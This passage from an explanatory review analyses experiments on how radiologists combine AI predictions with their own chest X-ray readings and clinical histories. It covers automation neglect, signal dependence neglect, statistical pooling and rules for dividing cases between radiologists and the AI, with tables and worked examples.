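| Nothing: treats the AI prediction as independent | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Her own reading of the same finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Her own readings and the AI predictions for all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The model of a reader who neglects the shared image fits far better than either of the other two models (p < 0.001 in both comparisons). Those two fit about equally badly. With b at 0.26, an AI prediction that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by only about 1.4.

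In all three models, b is well below d, so the finding of automation neglect doesn't depend on which model is right. The estimated amount of neglect does depend on the model, because b doubles in the most sophisticated one. The evidence for signal dependence neglect comes entirely from comparing the models.

That comparison also held when the researchers used a statistical method that doesn't require choosing how heavily to weight each instrument. It held for a larger group of findings with AI predictions (b = 0.26, d = 1.07) and for the overall judgement of whether an X-ray was abnormal (b = 0.24, d = 0.89). These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one technical choice, but they reuse the same radiologists and mostly the same readings, so they don't show that it would recur in a new experiment.

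Agarwal and colleagues registered in advance the groups of findings they would study, but not the updating models or how they would choose between them. Someone who chooses a model after seeing the data can find one that fits by luck. That risk is limited here because they compared only a few models, and the best one outperformed the others by a wide margin.

The small number of models is also a weakness, because none describes a radiologist who only partly allows for the fact that she and the AI read the same image. This case could well be the most realistic, and the estimates don't rule it out. The result is best understood as showing that radiologists behaved more like people who neglect the overlap than like people who allow for it fully.

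Both errors have also been found outside medicine. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Conlon and colleagues on how people under-respond to new information, and by Enke and Zimmermann on how people neglect the correlation between sources. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for "data-generating process") reports an experiment in which the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability. Participants moved towards the recommendation but still gave weight to their own first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate than people are. Reluctance to follow the AI is therefore probably not limited to radiologists or to predictions given as percentages.

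### Cases where the AI points the wrong way

The theory also predicts which cases the AI should help with. For every unaided reading, the researchers compared the likelihood ratio among patients in general with the one that allows for the radiologist's own reading, and sorted the cases by how the two compared. The table shows how much the deviation from the panel changed when the radiologist saw the AI prediction, so negative numbers are improvements. "Correct reasoner" is the benchmark from the boosted trees.

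| Where a reader who neglects the shared image would move | Share of cases | Observed effect | Correct reasoner | Model with neglect | Model without neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.018 | −0.143 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | +0.023 | −0.060 |

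Real radiologists got better in the first group and worse in the other two. A reader who reasoned correctly would have improved in all three, and so would a reader who only underweighted the AI. Only the model with signal dependence neglect reproduces the harm in cases where the AI prediction is in the wrong direction. It is also the only model in which readers raise their probabilities when the AI prediction is between 20% and 60%, as the radiologists did.

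The model correctly predicts the direction of the change in both groups but underestimates its size. In the first group, it predicts about a fifth of the radiologists' actual improvement, and the model without neglect comes closer. In the second group, which contains more than half the cases, it predicts almost no harm, but the radiologists' deviation rose by 0.032.

Some of the mismatch may come from regression to the mean, because the unaided reading both determines a case's group and serves as the baseline. This could exaggerate the improvement in the first group and the harm in the second, but it can't easily explain the harm in the third. Unaided readings in that group had already gone too far in the direction the AI points, so regression to the mean should have brought the next reading back towards the panel's answer. The radiologists moved further from the panel instead, which makes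 this group the best evidence in the table for signal dependence neglect.

On average across the groups, a correct reasoner would have reduced the deviation by about 0.077, roughly a third of its usual value of 0.22. The radiologists' deviation instead rose by about 0.002.

### Reporting the higher number

A radiologist might follow a simpler rule and report the higher of her own probability and the AI's. She could have good reason to, since a lawyer may later ask her why she ruled out a possible cancer that the AI had flagged. This rule would also explain why middling AI predictions pushed readings up. In the invented example, it would raise her reported probability from 30% to 50%.

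In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists lowered their probabilities on average when the AI prediction was below 20%. A radiologist who always reported the higher of their own probability and the AI's would never do this. They found that the readings better matched a model with signal dependence neglect, in which radiologists treat the AI prediction and their own reading as independent evidence.

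It is harder to rule out that radiologists do revise downward, but less readily than upward. The updating equation can't represent this difference because it uses the same coefficient b in both directions. The researchers also tried a more flexible equation with squared terms, which could capture some asymmetry of this kind. It gave nearly the same boundary between cases that radiologists would follow up and cases they wouldn't, which makes a large asymmetry less likely.

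### How much depends on the radiologists' own scale

The equation uses radiologists' stated probabilities without adjustment, and these were too high. They averaged 23% over the whole experiment, while the panel identified the two main findings in 14.7% of cases. This makes the evidence for both errors harder to interpret.

Suppose the panel finds an opacity in only 20% of the cases that a radiologist rates at 30%. The boosted trees learn this from the data, so the benchmark estimate is lower than hers even if the AI prediction adds nothing. Staying at 30% then counts as a failure to use the AI correctly, although her only error is that her own estimates are too high. For the same reason, some of the 0.077 that a correct reasoner would gain does not come from the AI, and a hospital could obtain that part by recalibrating each radiologist's estimates.

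How a radiologist uses the probability scale also affects d. If she habitually gives high probabilities, she will do so both with and without the AI. Her two readings will therefore be similar, and d will be close to 1, whether or not she has carefully weighed her own evidence against the AI's.

To test this, Agarwal and colleagues converted each radiologist's unaided probabilities into the rates at which the panel found the condition. The model with signal dependence neglect again fitted best, with a J-statistic of 93 against 551 and 420 for the other two models. But b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, each with a standard error of 0.02. The two weights are now nearly equal, so automation neglect almost disappears. All three J-statistics are much higher than before, so none of the models seems to describe the calibrated readings well.

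The finding that radiologists neglect signal dependence therefore holds up under the most important check. How much they underweight the AI is much less certain, because estimates range from a factor of three to hardly at all, depending on how one measures the radiologist's own opinion.

### Bad reasoning or wrong beliefs

A radiologist could reach the wrong conclusion by reasoning badly, or by reasoning well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. Agarwal and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

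Radiologists' errors in combining the AI prediction with their own reading may well come from mistaken beliefs. To combine the sources correctly, a radiologist has to know how often similar patients with similar AI predictions turn out to have the finding. The boosted trees learned this from thousands of readings labeled with the panel's answers. The radiologists had been told how accurate the AI was and had looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions, so they had little chance to learn how its errors overlapped with their own.

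The radiologists may also have taken the AI's probabilities too literally. Those probabilities were too high on average, so a prediction of 50% didn't mean that half of such patients had the finding. Before starting, participants had to answer true-or-false questions correctly, including one on whether an 80% prediction means the AI predicts that 80 out of 100 cases have the condition. That definition is correct, but it may have encouraged them to believe the numbers. A radiologist who allows for the fact that she and the AI are using the same image, but takes its inflated probabilities at face value, would also raise her estimate when she should lower it. None of the three models describes such a reader.

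The right fix depends on the cause of the problem. A hospital could correct wrong beliefs by recalibrating the AI and showing radiologists how past cases turned out, but a habit of treating all evidence as independent might be harder to change.

### Differences between radiologists

The estimates so far describe an average radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated b and d for each radiologist separately, using the model with signal dependence neglect. The individual weights centre on roughly the same values as the pooled ones, but some radiologists neglected the AI prediction more than others. Each radiologist contributed at most 240 pairs of readings, and chance would make such estimates look more varied than the radiologists really are, so the researchers pulled each estimate towards the group average.

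Confidence is one plausible source of these differences. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* suggests that people who are surer of their own assessment give it more weight, and that this is harmful when their confidence is unjustified. This would fit Martin's finding that better-calibrated radiologists gained more from the AI than equally accurate colleagues. But the explanation was proposed after the fact, and nobody has tested it by changing radiologists' confidence.

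### What a formula gets from the same readings

With statistical pooling, radiologists don't have to weigh the AI prediction against their own reading themselves. A formula combines the two, using weights estimated together from cases with known answers, so the weights account for whatever information the two sources share. Irwig and colleagues pooled readings with prior information in this way.

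Agarwal and colleagues used a logistic regression to combine the AI predictions with readings that radiologists made with the clinical history but without the AI. The combination has an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The combination ranks patients better than 86% of the radiologists do, and the AI alone ranks them better than 78% do.

The advantage of pooling depends on the finding and on who sets the diagnostic standard. For edema, the AI alone outperforms 42% of radiologists and the combination outperforms 47%, but for pneumothorax and atelectasis the share doesn't rise at all. For the two main findings together, the share rises by 8 points when the expert panel sets the standard, but by 20 points, from 43% to 63%, when the other participants set it from readings made with the history. The larger gain would be expected if participants agree with one another more than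 with the AI, because the radiologist's reading would then add more to the combination.

The 0.88 measures how well the regression fits the readings used to estimate it. A formula with two weights and a constant can't overfit much, but it would probably do somewhat worse on another hospital's patients or with a different AI. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that radiologists might change their answers if they knew a formula would use them. A radiologist who distrusted the AI could exaggerate her probabilities so that they outweigh the AI's.

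Agarwal and colleagues don't report an AUC for radiologists who saw the AI prediction and combined it with their own reading themselves, which would be the obvious comparison for the formula. Yu and colleagues do, for 15 findings and for radiologists in five groups by their unaided AUC. With the AI prediction on the screen, the average AUC was 0.77 in the lowest group, 0.81, 0.87 and 0.89 in the next three, and 0.92 in the highest. These figures cover different findings from the 0.88, so they don't show whether the formula would have had a higher AUC than the assisted radiologists.

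One test of whether radiologists underweight the AI's predictions requires no updating equation. A reader who combined the sources correctly would rank patients at least as well as the AI alone, because she has both its prediction and her own reading. On nearly the same set of findings, the AI alone outperformed 87% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions should therefore have brought the weakest radiologists close to the level of the strongest. But a gap of 0.15 remained, which suggests that at least the weaker radiologists gave too much weight to their own readings. The lowest group's figure is imprecise, however, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.83.

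## Whether a displayed AI prediction weakens the use of the history

The usual argument for having radiologists work with AI is that each has something the other lacks. According to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, algorithms are fast and find subtle patterns, radiologists supply clinical context and judgement, and their errors only partly overlap. To supply that context, radiologists must keep using the history once an AI prediction is on the screen. They seemed to do so in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where the history helped about as much, on average, with the AI prediction as without it. However, *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, concludes that the AI prediction can displace the history.

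The paper's abstract describes radiologists reading chest X-rays with varied access to AI predictions and clinical history. Agarwal and colleagues used the same kind of design and published their data, so the paper may be a second analysis of their experiment, but its data source isn't given in the abstract. If it uses the same readings, its results have to be compatible with the averages from the first analysis. If the readings are new, different radiologists or a different algorithm could explain some of the disagreement.

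### A reversal in the cases that need the history

Without AI, the clinical history brought radiologists' readings closer to what the abstract calls a fully informed benchmark, and it helped most in the cases where its measured value was greatest. When radiologists saw both the history and the AI prediction, this relationship reversed, and their readings moved farther from the benchmark in those cases.

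Suppose a radiologist thinks a faint shadow on an X-ray has a 20% chance of being pneumonia (odds of 0.25). The request lists the fever and cough from the earlier example, which multiply the odds by four, so she should go up to 50%. She also sees a low AI prediction, which multiplies the odds by 0.4 after allowing for the fact that she and the AI read the same X-ray. Together, the X-ray and the AI prediction give odds of 0.1, or 9%. The fever and cough still multiply those odds by four, so she should answer 29%, but she will answer 9% if the AI prediction leads her to forget the request.

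In this invented case, the history should shift the radiologist's estimate by 30 percentage points without the AI and by 20 points with it. A smaller shift with the AI therefore does not prove that she has neglected the history.

### How much of the loss is rational

The INSEAD researchers used a Bayesian signal-extraction model to separate neglect of the history from sensible reweighting. Such a model treats each source as a noisy measurement and weights it by its precision, or inverse variance. An AI prediction makes the evidence from the image more precise, so the history adds less. They found that the history lost about 2.6 times as much value as this reweighting would justify.

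A simple version of such a model shows what that could mean. Let x be the precision of the radiologist's own view of the image, h the precision of the history, and a the precision that the AI adds beyond what she has already seen. For a reader who weights everything correctly, the history reduces the expected squared error by:

without the AI: 1/x − 1/(x + h)

with the AI: 1/(x + a) − 1/(x + a + h)

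The table uses invented precisions of x = 3, h = 1 and a = 2.

| Reader | Error without the history | Error with the history | Value of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| AI prediction, correct weights | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| AI prediction, loss 2.6 times as large | 0.200 | 0.247 | −0.047 |

When the AI prediction is displayed, the history's value falls by 0.050 for the correct reader. For a reader whose loss is 2.6 times as large, it falls by 0.130, which is more than its original value, so the history now makes her estimate worse. With both sources, she does barely better than she would with the history and no AI.

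The ratio depends on how much new information the AI prediction adds. If the prediction mostly repeats what the radiologist has already seen, *a* is close to zero, and a reader who combines the evidence correctly would lose almost nothing. Modeling the prediction as fully independent evidence would therefore make too much of the loss look justified. Radiologists who make the same mistake, called signal dependence neglect, would overrate the evidence from the image and see less need for the history.

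The reversal is potentially stronger evidence of a mistake than the ratio. Even a perfect AI could only make the history useless, not harmful, to a reader who used it correctly, so no value of a would justify readings that get worse when the history is added. If the combined readings are farther from the benchmark than readings made with the AI prediction and no history, the history did harm. But if they are farther only than readings made with the history and no AI prediction, the AI may have been wrong about those patients.

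### How the average could stay the same

The average interaction in the main experiment was 0.001, which is compatible with a large loss in some cases. The bottom row of the next table matches the averages that Agarwal and colleagues found, and the other numbers are invented. Negative numbers mean that the history brought readings closer to the panel.

| Cases | Share | Effect of the history without the AI | Effect of the history with the AI |
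|---|---|---|---|
| History matters a lot | 25% | −0.030 | +0.010 |
| History matters little | 75% | −0.002 | −0.014 |
| All | 100% | −0.009 | −0.008 |

The averages match only because the history has become seven times as useful in the cases where it matters little. This is odd but possible, since the AI's predictions were often too high and an unremarkable history might help a radiologist resist them.

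A simpler explanation is that the average is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.009 to 0.011. If the history's effect in the second row had stayed at −0.002, the interaction would have been 0.010, just inside the interval. The main experiment therefore neither contradicts nor supports the INSEAD result.

Other data suggest that the benefit can vary widely between cases even when it is small on average. Sharma and colleagues compared readers of the same X-ray and found that those who mentioned the clinical context did slightly better on average. They did better on some images, worse on almost as many, and equally well on 43.9%. Some of those differences must be due to chance, because two radiologists often disagree about an image regardless of what they know about the patient.

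### Attention, effort and skill

The INSEAD researchers think the AI changed what radiologists paid attention to rather than how hard they worked. Radiologists stayed active when the AI prediction was displayed, but they engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the prediction.

The reading times in the main experiment are consistent with this account but add little to it. The history added 8.1 seconds per case without the AI and 6.9 seconds with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Total time also doesn't show whether radiologists spent those seconds on the request or on the X-ray. Gaze recordings could show this, but *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) says that AI's influence on how radiologists analyse images is still unclear.

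A bonus for accuracy might keep radiologists reading the request when they have an AI prediction. In the new-cases design, radiologists who couldn't win the bonus spent 11.1 extra seconds on a case with a history when they had no AI prediction, but only 1.7 extra seconds when they had one. For those who could win it, the extra time rose from 5.2 seconds without a prediction to 12.9 with one. These estimates are so noisy that chance could easily explain the whole pattern.

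One result is evidence against the idea that a displayed AI prediction weakens the use of the history. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, seeing the AI's prediction moved their judgments 6.2 points closer to it if they had no history and 5.2 points closer if they had one. The difference is about twice its standard error. The history seems to have slightly weakened the AI's influence on this judgment, although the comparison doesn't single out the cases where the history mattered most.

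The INSEAD researchers found the loss in both clear and ambiguous cases, and in every group of radiologists except the most skilled. They conclude that simple rules about when to show the AI prediction probably won't remove the loss. A hospital could in principle reserve the combined display for its most skilled radiologists, but it would first need to identify them. It would also be relying on a subgroup result, which is often less certain than the overall result.

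### How the benchmark could create the pattern

To find out where the history matters, a researcher has to measure its value in each case. One way is to compare readings made with and without the history, but chance errors in those readings can then make it look as if the AI prediction weakens radiologists' use of the history.

Suppose that neither the history nor the AI has any effect, and that every group of readers would average a deviation of 0.20 on every case in the long run. By luck, the readers with only the history average 0.15 on half the cases and 0.25 on the other half. In the first half, the history appears to reduce the deviation by 0.05. The readings with both the history and the AI average 0.20 on those cases, so adding the AI appears to increase the deviation by 0.05 on the cases where the history seemed to help most.

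Chance errors of this size are realistic. Agarwal and colleagues had about 16 readings per case with the history and no AI. If readings of the same case have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between two averages of 16 readings has a standard error of about 7 points, much larger than the history's average benefit of about one point. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring the history's value with half of the readings and testing for crowding out with the other half. They can also compare readings with the AI alone to readings with both the AI and the history, since they don't use either set to decide in which cases the history is valuable. If the reversal disappears under either check, it was probably an artefact.

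The people who set the benchmark matter too, as they did for the average effect of the history. Agarwal and colleagues' alternative standards show how much they could affect the interaction:

| Diagnostic standard | Effect of the history without the AI | Effect of the history with the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | −0.009 | −0.008 | +0.001 |
| Other participants, with the history | −0.014 | −0.007 | +0.007 |
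| Other participants, X-ray only | +0.003 | −0.005 | −0.008 |

The standard error of each difference is 0.005, so none is clearly distinguishable from chance. If the estimates are taken at face value, the AI prediction halves the history's benefit when the standard comes from participants who had the history, but increases it when the standard comes from participants who didn't. Both changes would occur if the AI prediction reduced the history's influence on the readings, because radiologists would then agree less with participants who had read the history and more with those who hadn't, regardless of who was right. If the INSEAD result also changed sign depending on the standard, it would show that the history had less influence, but not that the readings were less accurate.

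Third, the AI may be less accurate for patients whose history suggests a high risk of disease. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025), researchers used notes written before the X-ray to estimate how likely each disease was, then tested image models on patients with different estimates. The models did worse on patients whose notes suggested a high risk, though this may be because those X-rays are harder to read. A radiologist who shifted her answer equally far towards the AI's prediction for every patient could then lose the most accuracy on high-risk patients, even if she read every request carefully. Researchers could also use this method to measure the history's value without relying on the answers of any radiologist in the experiment.

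A more direct test would give the history its own weight in the updating equation:

log-odds with the AI and the history = b × AI term + d × log-odds from the X-ray alone + k × change in log-odds due to the history

The AI crowds out the history if k is smaller than d. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading, but that weight covers the X-ray and the history together, so the history could have lost much more than 12% of its influence without anyone noticing. Their repeated-cases design already supplies the readings needed to compare k with d. Researchers would have to correct for chance errors in the measured change due to the history, which would make k look too small.

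### Follow-up recommendations under the four conditions

A radiologist's recommendation may matter more to the patient than a difference of a few points in estimated probability. Patel, at the University of Saskatchewan, analysed 40,285 decisions from the main experiment about whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The table gives the odds of recommending treatment or follow-up relative to readings with the history alone, so 1.12 means the odds were 12% higher.

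| AI confidence | AI prediction without the history | AI prediction with the history |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Upper half | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Lower half | 0.92 | 0.88 |

In each row, adding the history to the AI prediction lowers the odds by about 4% to 6%. The AI's effect is much larger when its confidence is high. If radiologists with only the history recommended follow-up for 30% of such cases, these ratios would imply rates of about 42% with only the AI prediction and 40% with both.

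The history may have restrained radiologists a little, but it didn't stop them from following a confident AI. This doesn't show that the AI weakened the history's influence, because we would need to know how much the history changed recommendations without an AI prediction, and Patel's abstract gives no odds ratio for the X-ray alone. The odds ratios also don't show whether recommending more follow-up was right.

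Patel also found that radiologists with significant AI experience had about half the odds of recommending follow-up (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.31 to 0.91). They may have learned to be less alarmed by the AI, but the study did not assign their experience, so they could differ from the others in many other ways.

### Recording a reading before the AI prediction appears

If the AI prediction draws attention away from the history, a hospital could have the radiologist read the image with the history first, record her assessment, and only then see the prediction. She would have the history in mind during her first search, when it helped most in the experiment by Berbaum and colleagues. The record would also show later whether the prediction had led her to abandon a conclusion the history supported.

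The second-look design of Agarwal and colleagues comes close to testing this. Half of the patients came with the history, and the radiologists had already used it to record a reading for those patients before they saw the AI prediction. Having recorded that reading didn't noticeably reduce the AI's influence. The prediction moved their readings about 4.6 points closer to it, compared with 4.0 in the new-cases design, where they had no earlier reading. The AI's effect on their deviation from the panel was almost identical in the two designs.

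This is only weak evidence against the remedy. The standard error of the difference in accuracy was 0.008, nearly as large as the average benefit of the history, and the figures combine patients with and without a history. The radiologists also went through all 50 patients before starting again, so they may have forgotten the reasons for their first answers. In a clinic, the AI prediction could appear seconds after the radiologist records her reading.

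A first reading could also worsen the opposite problem, automation neglect. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, people seemed to give the AI more weight the more accurate they believed it to be. A radiologist who has written down her reading may defend it whether it rests on a good use of the history or on a misread rib shadow. Statistical pooling avoids this because she never has to revise her reading.

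A proper test would randomly assign radiologists to see the history first, the AI prediction first, or both at once, and would record a reading after each step. If the prediction weakens the use of the history by drawing attention early, the history should lose most of its value when the prediction comes first and little when the history comes first. If radiologists instead discount the history whenever a precise-looking number is available, the order should make little difference.

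Until someone tests whether a displayed AI prediction weakens the use of the history, results from readings without the history may be a poor guide to ordinary practice. For example, *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses the new-cases data to compare the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with the AI prediction, but leaves out every reading made with a history to keep the comparison simple. Its 2,385 X-ray readings with the AI prediction were all made without a history, so they can't show whether seeing the prediction leads radiologists to use the history less.

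## The case for dividing cases between radiologists and AI

Showing the radiologist everything and pooling separate readings both require a radiologist for every case. Agarwal and colleagues argue that many cases don't need one. If radiologists are bad at combining an AI prediction with their own reading, a hospital can let the AI decide the cases where its prediction is clear-cut and have radiologists read the rest, mostly without seeing the prediction.

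The argument starts by comparing radiologists alone, radiologists who see the AI prediction, and the AI alone. When the AI prediction was below 20%, radiologists who saw it came closer to the panel's answer than radiologists who didn't, but the AI alone came closer still. Seeing the prediction didn't make radiologists faster, so the hospital would be paying for a radiologist's reading that made the answer less accurate than the AI's alone. When the prediction was in the middle of the scale, radiologists did better than the AI, and they did best without seeing its prediction. Few patients had predictions above 80%, so the data provide little evidence about them.

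### The price of a miss and of a reading

Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a delegation problem. For each value s of the AI prediction, the hospital chooses the way of reading with the lowest total cost:

total cost = m × V(s) + C

V(s) is the expected loss from wrong decisions, measured in missed findings. A false alarm counts as about half a missed finding, which was the typical ratio in the radiologists' own follow-up recommendations. A missed finding costs m dollars. The researchers don't know m, so they solved the problem for values from $1 to $100,000. C is the cost of the radiologist's time. It is $10 a case with or without the AI prediction, which is roughly what the researchers paid, and zero if the AI decides alone.

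The next table gives invented losses for two kinds of case, in missed findings per 100 cases.

| AI prediction | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with the prediction | Radiologist who combines correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Middling | 22 | 16 | 18 | 12 |

Suppose a miss costs $50. For a middling prediction, the AI alone costs 0.22 × $50 = $11 and a radiologist alone costs 0.16 × $50 + $10 = $18, so the AI should decide. If a miss costs $1,000, the AI alone costs $220 and a radiologist alone costs $170, so the radiologist should read the case. The two options cost the same when a miss costs about $167. For a low prediction, the AI should decide whatever a miss costs, because the radiologist is more expensive and less accurate. In this example, radiologists should never read with the prediction on the screen, because one of the other options is always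 better.

The best division of cases would be different if radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own information correctly. A radiologist who did so should read the cases with middling predictions once a miss costs more than $100. She should always see the prediction when she reads a case, because it costs nothing and she can't expect it to make her decisions worse. When the prediction is low, she would make the same decision as the AI, so the hospital would be paying her $10 for a reading that didn't change the decision.

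In the real data, the researchers averaged the loss for each patient under each way of reading, then fitted a smooth curve through those averages to estimate how the loss varies with the AI prediction.

### Results for airspace opacity

If a missed airspace opacity costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case, mostly because a radiologist's reading costs $10. A radiologist working alone has an average loss of about 0.124 missed findings per case. At $100 a miss, she would have to reduce the AI's loss by 0.1 per case to cover the $10, and few cases leave that much room for improvement.

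As the cost of a miss rises, the $10 for a radiologist's reading matters less, and the hospital should choose the most accurate way of reading each case. Even then, radiologists read only 51% of cases, most of them without the AI prediction. The AI decides the other 49% because its decisions agree better with the panel, not because it is cheaper. Compared with having a radiologist read every case alone, this division leads to better decisions and saves $4.90 a case, which is 49% of $10. The gains are similar when compared with showing every radiologist the prediction.

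The division would be quite different if radiologists combined the sources correctly. At a cost of $10,000 per miss, the AI would decide the 21% of cases where the radiologist would only confirm its decision, and a radiologist with the prediction would read the other 79%. The advice to have radiologists and AI work separately therefore depends on errors that better training or a different AI might reduce. In an interview with MIT IDE, Alex Moehring, who worked on the experiment, suggests training people to reason better about probabilities, or training an AI to concentrate on what the radiologist isn't already looking at. Such an AI might be a better assistant but less accurate by itself, and so a worse choice for deciding cases alone.

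The results are similar for cardiomediastinal abnormality. They are also similar when the researchers price the radiologist's actual reading time at $3.60 a minute instead of using a flat $10 per case.

A rule of never recommending treatment would have a loss of about 16 per 100 cases, because the panel found an airspace opacity in about 16% of them. That is not very far above the radiologists' loss of 12.4. The division also relies on the panel's answers as the standard. The AI outperformed far fewer radiologists when other participants set the standard, so more cases could well go to radiologists under a different one. The researchers calculated the division's results from existing readings and didn't test it on new patients.

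### A reading covers more than one finding

The $4.90 saving assumes that only one finding matters. A radiologist who opens an X-ray to look for an opacity also checks the heart, the ribs and everything else for the same $10, so a hospital saves that money only if the AI can settle every question about the image.

If the AI could settle 49% of cases for each of two findings, and its predictions for the two were unrelated, it could settle both in only 24% of patients, and the saving would fall to $2.40. Clear predictions for the two often occur together, because a healthy chest has neither finding, so the real saving would probably be between $2.40 and $4.90. Adding a third and a fourth finding would reduce it further. The AI gave predictions for only 15 of the 104 findings on the experiment's form, so someone would still have to check the images for the other 89.

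Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that their approach best suits patients whose treating doctor knows which finding is of interest. A follow-up X-ray to check whether a known pneumonia has cleared might qualify. But the doctor would then need to put a clear question on the request form, and a third of the forms in the Marrakech audit had no stated purpose for the examination.

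A more cautious version would use the AI to postpone a radiologist's reading instead of replacing it. The hospital could put X-rays with low predictions for every available finding at the back of the queue. This would save no radiologist time, but radiologists would still check for the other 89 findings.

### What a radiologist can infer from receiving a case

In the experiment, a radiologist who read a case without the AI prediction did not know what the AI had predicted. In a hospital that divides cases, she could infer that the prediction was unclear, because otherwise the AI would have decided the case.

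Suppose 16% of all patients have an opacity, and the AI decides half the cases, of which 5% have one. Of the cases left for radiologists, 27% do. A radiologist who knows this should start from odds of 0.37 instead of 0.19, nearly twice as high. If nobody tells her, she may keep reading as though the rate were 16%. Once she knows, her readings will differ from those the researchers used to decide how to divide the cases.

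Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a method that allows for this response. They tested it outside medicine, with members of the public judging whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers had adjusted its probabilities to match how often statements were actually true. The method has three steps:

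1. Show people the AI's probability x for each statement and measure how often they judge correctly. Call this V(x).
2. Compare V(x) with the accuracy of simply following the AI, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let the AI decide wherever following it is more accurate.
3. To predict how people will do on the remaining statements without seeing the AI's probability for each, take the average probability of those statements and look up V at that average.

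In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each. They did worse than the AI when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, and better in between. At 50%, where the AI was no better than a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time.

The third step accounts for what people infer from receiving a case. Suppose the AI accepts every statement it rates above 58% and people judge the rest. An older method, which Agarwal and colleagues also used for the radiologists, predicts 61.2% accuracy by assuming that people judge these statements as accurately as they did when the statements were mixed with all the others. The new method predicts 65.3% if people know what kind of statements they are getting. A hospital that ignored a difference of that size would underrate its radiologists and leave too many cases to the AI.

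The researchers then tried five arrangements on 2,000 new participants. The observed figures below come from the reported differences between arrangements.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides clear cases, people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides clear cases, people judge the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
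| People judge everything and see one of three AI ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People judge everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI did about 2.5 percentage points better than showing people every AI probability. Once the AI had taken the clear cases, showing people its probability for the others added only 0.2 points. These results are good support for dividing cases, because the researchers made their predictions before testing them on new people. They also weaken the case for pooling in this task, because even the best formula for combining people's own probabilities with the AI's did no better than the best division.

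The method may work less well for X-rays. It assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI's signal conveys, and Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky note that this assumption usually fails when the person and the AI have information in common. Fact-checkers and the AI had little information in common. Only the fact-checkers could search the web, and their assessments were weakly correlated with the AI's probabilities (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). But a radiologist and an image-only AI use the same image. A rib shadow that leads to a middling AI prediction may also confuse the radiologist, so the cases she receives could be harder for her than their average probability suggests. She may also count the shadow twice, once when she sees it and again when she infers that the AI's prediction was uncertain.

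The benefit of dividing cases also depends on which AI is used. When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky replaced GPT-4o with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol in their calculations, the best division still left a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller one than with GPT-4o. But this division was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

### Cases decided without anyone reading the history

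If an image-only AI decides a case alone, nobody uses the clinical history. The rule that Agarwal and colleagues derived uses only the AI prediction, so it treats a patient with a fever and a bad cough the same as a patient who needs a routine X-ray before an operation.

Suppose a well-calibrated AI gives both patients a 12% chance of pneumonia, which is low enough under the rule for the AI to decide. If the fever and cough multiply the odds by four, as in the earlier example, the first patient's probability rises to 35%, just above the typical radiologist's threshold of 33%. A radiologist who had read the request would recommend treatment or follow-up, but the AI would send him home. At a prediction of 5%, the same history would raise the probability to only 17%, and leaving the case to the AI would do no harm. The history can therefore change the decision when the AI's prediction is fairly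 low, but rarely when it is very low.

The average benefit of the history in the experiment was only about one percentage point, so leaving it out may make little difference for most patients, but the loss could be large for the few it would have helped. A hospital could reduce this risk by including the history in the rule, for instance by sending every patient with a fever to a radiologist unless the AI prediction was extremely low. Somebody would first have to record the fever in a form that a computer can use, which is also a problem for pooling.

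In a November 2026 study, *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, a neural network learns how to divide cases between radiologists and AI. For each X-ray, the network receives the AI prediction, the finding in question and a numerical summary of the image. It estimates how well the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI prediction would do, subtracts a penalty from the two options that involve a radiologist, and chooses the option with the highest score. The researchers can change the penalty later without retraining the network.

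They trained the network on 259 patients from the new-cases design and tested it on the other 65. The score is one minus the deviation from the panel, so higher is better.

| Cost of asking a radiologist | Airspace opacity: score | Share sent to radiologists | Cardiomediastinal abnormality: score | Share sent to radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.795 | 94% | 0.768 | 78% |
| 0.02 | 0.774 | 54% | 0.767 | 2% |
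| 0.05 | 0.720 | 8% | 0.768 | 0% |
| 0.10 or more | 0.697 | 0% | 0.768 | 0% |

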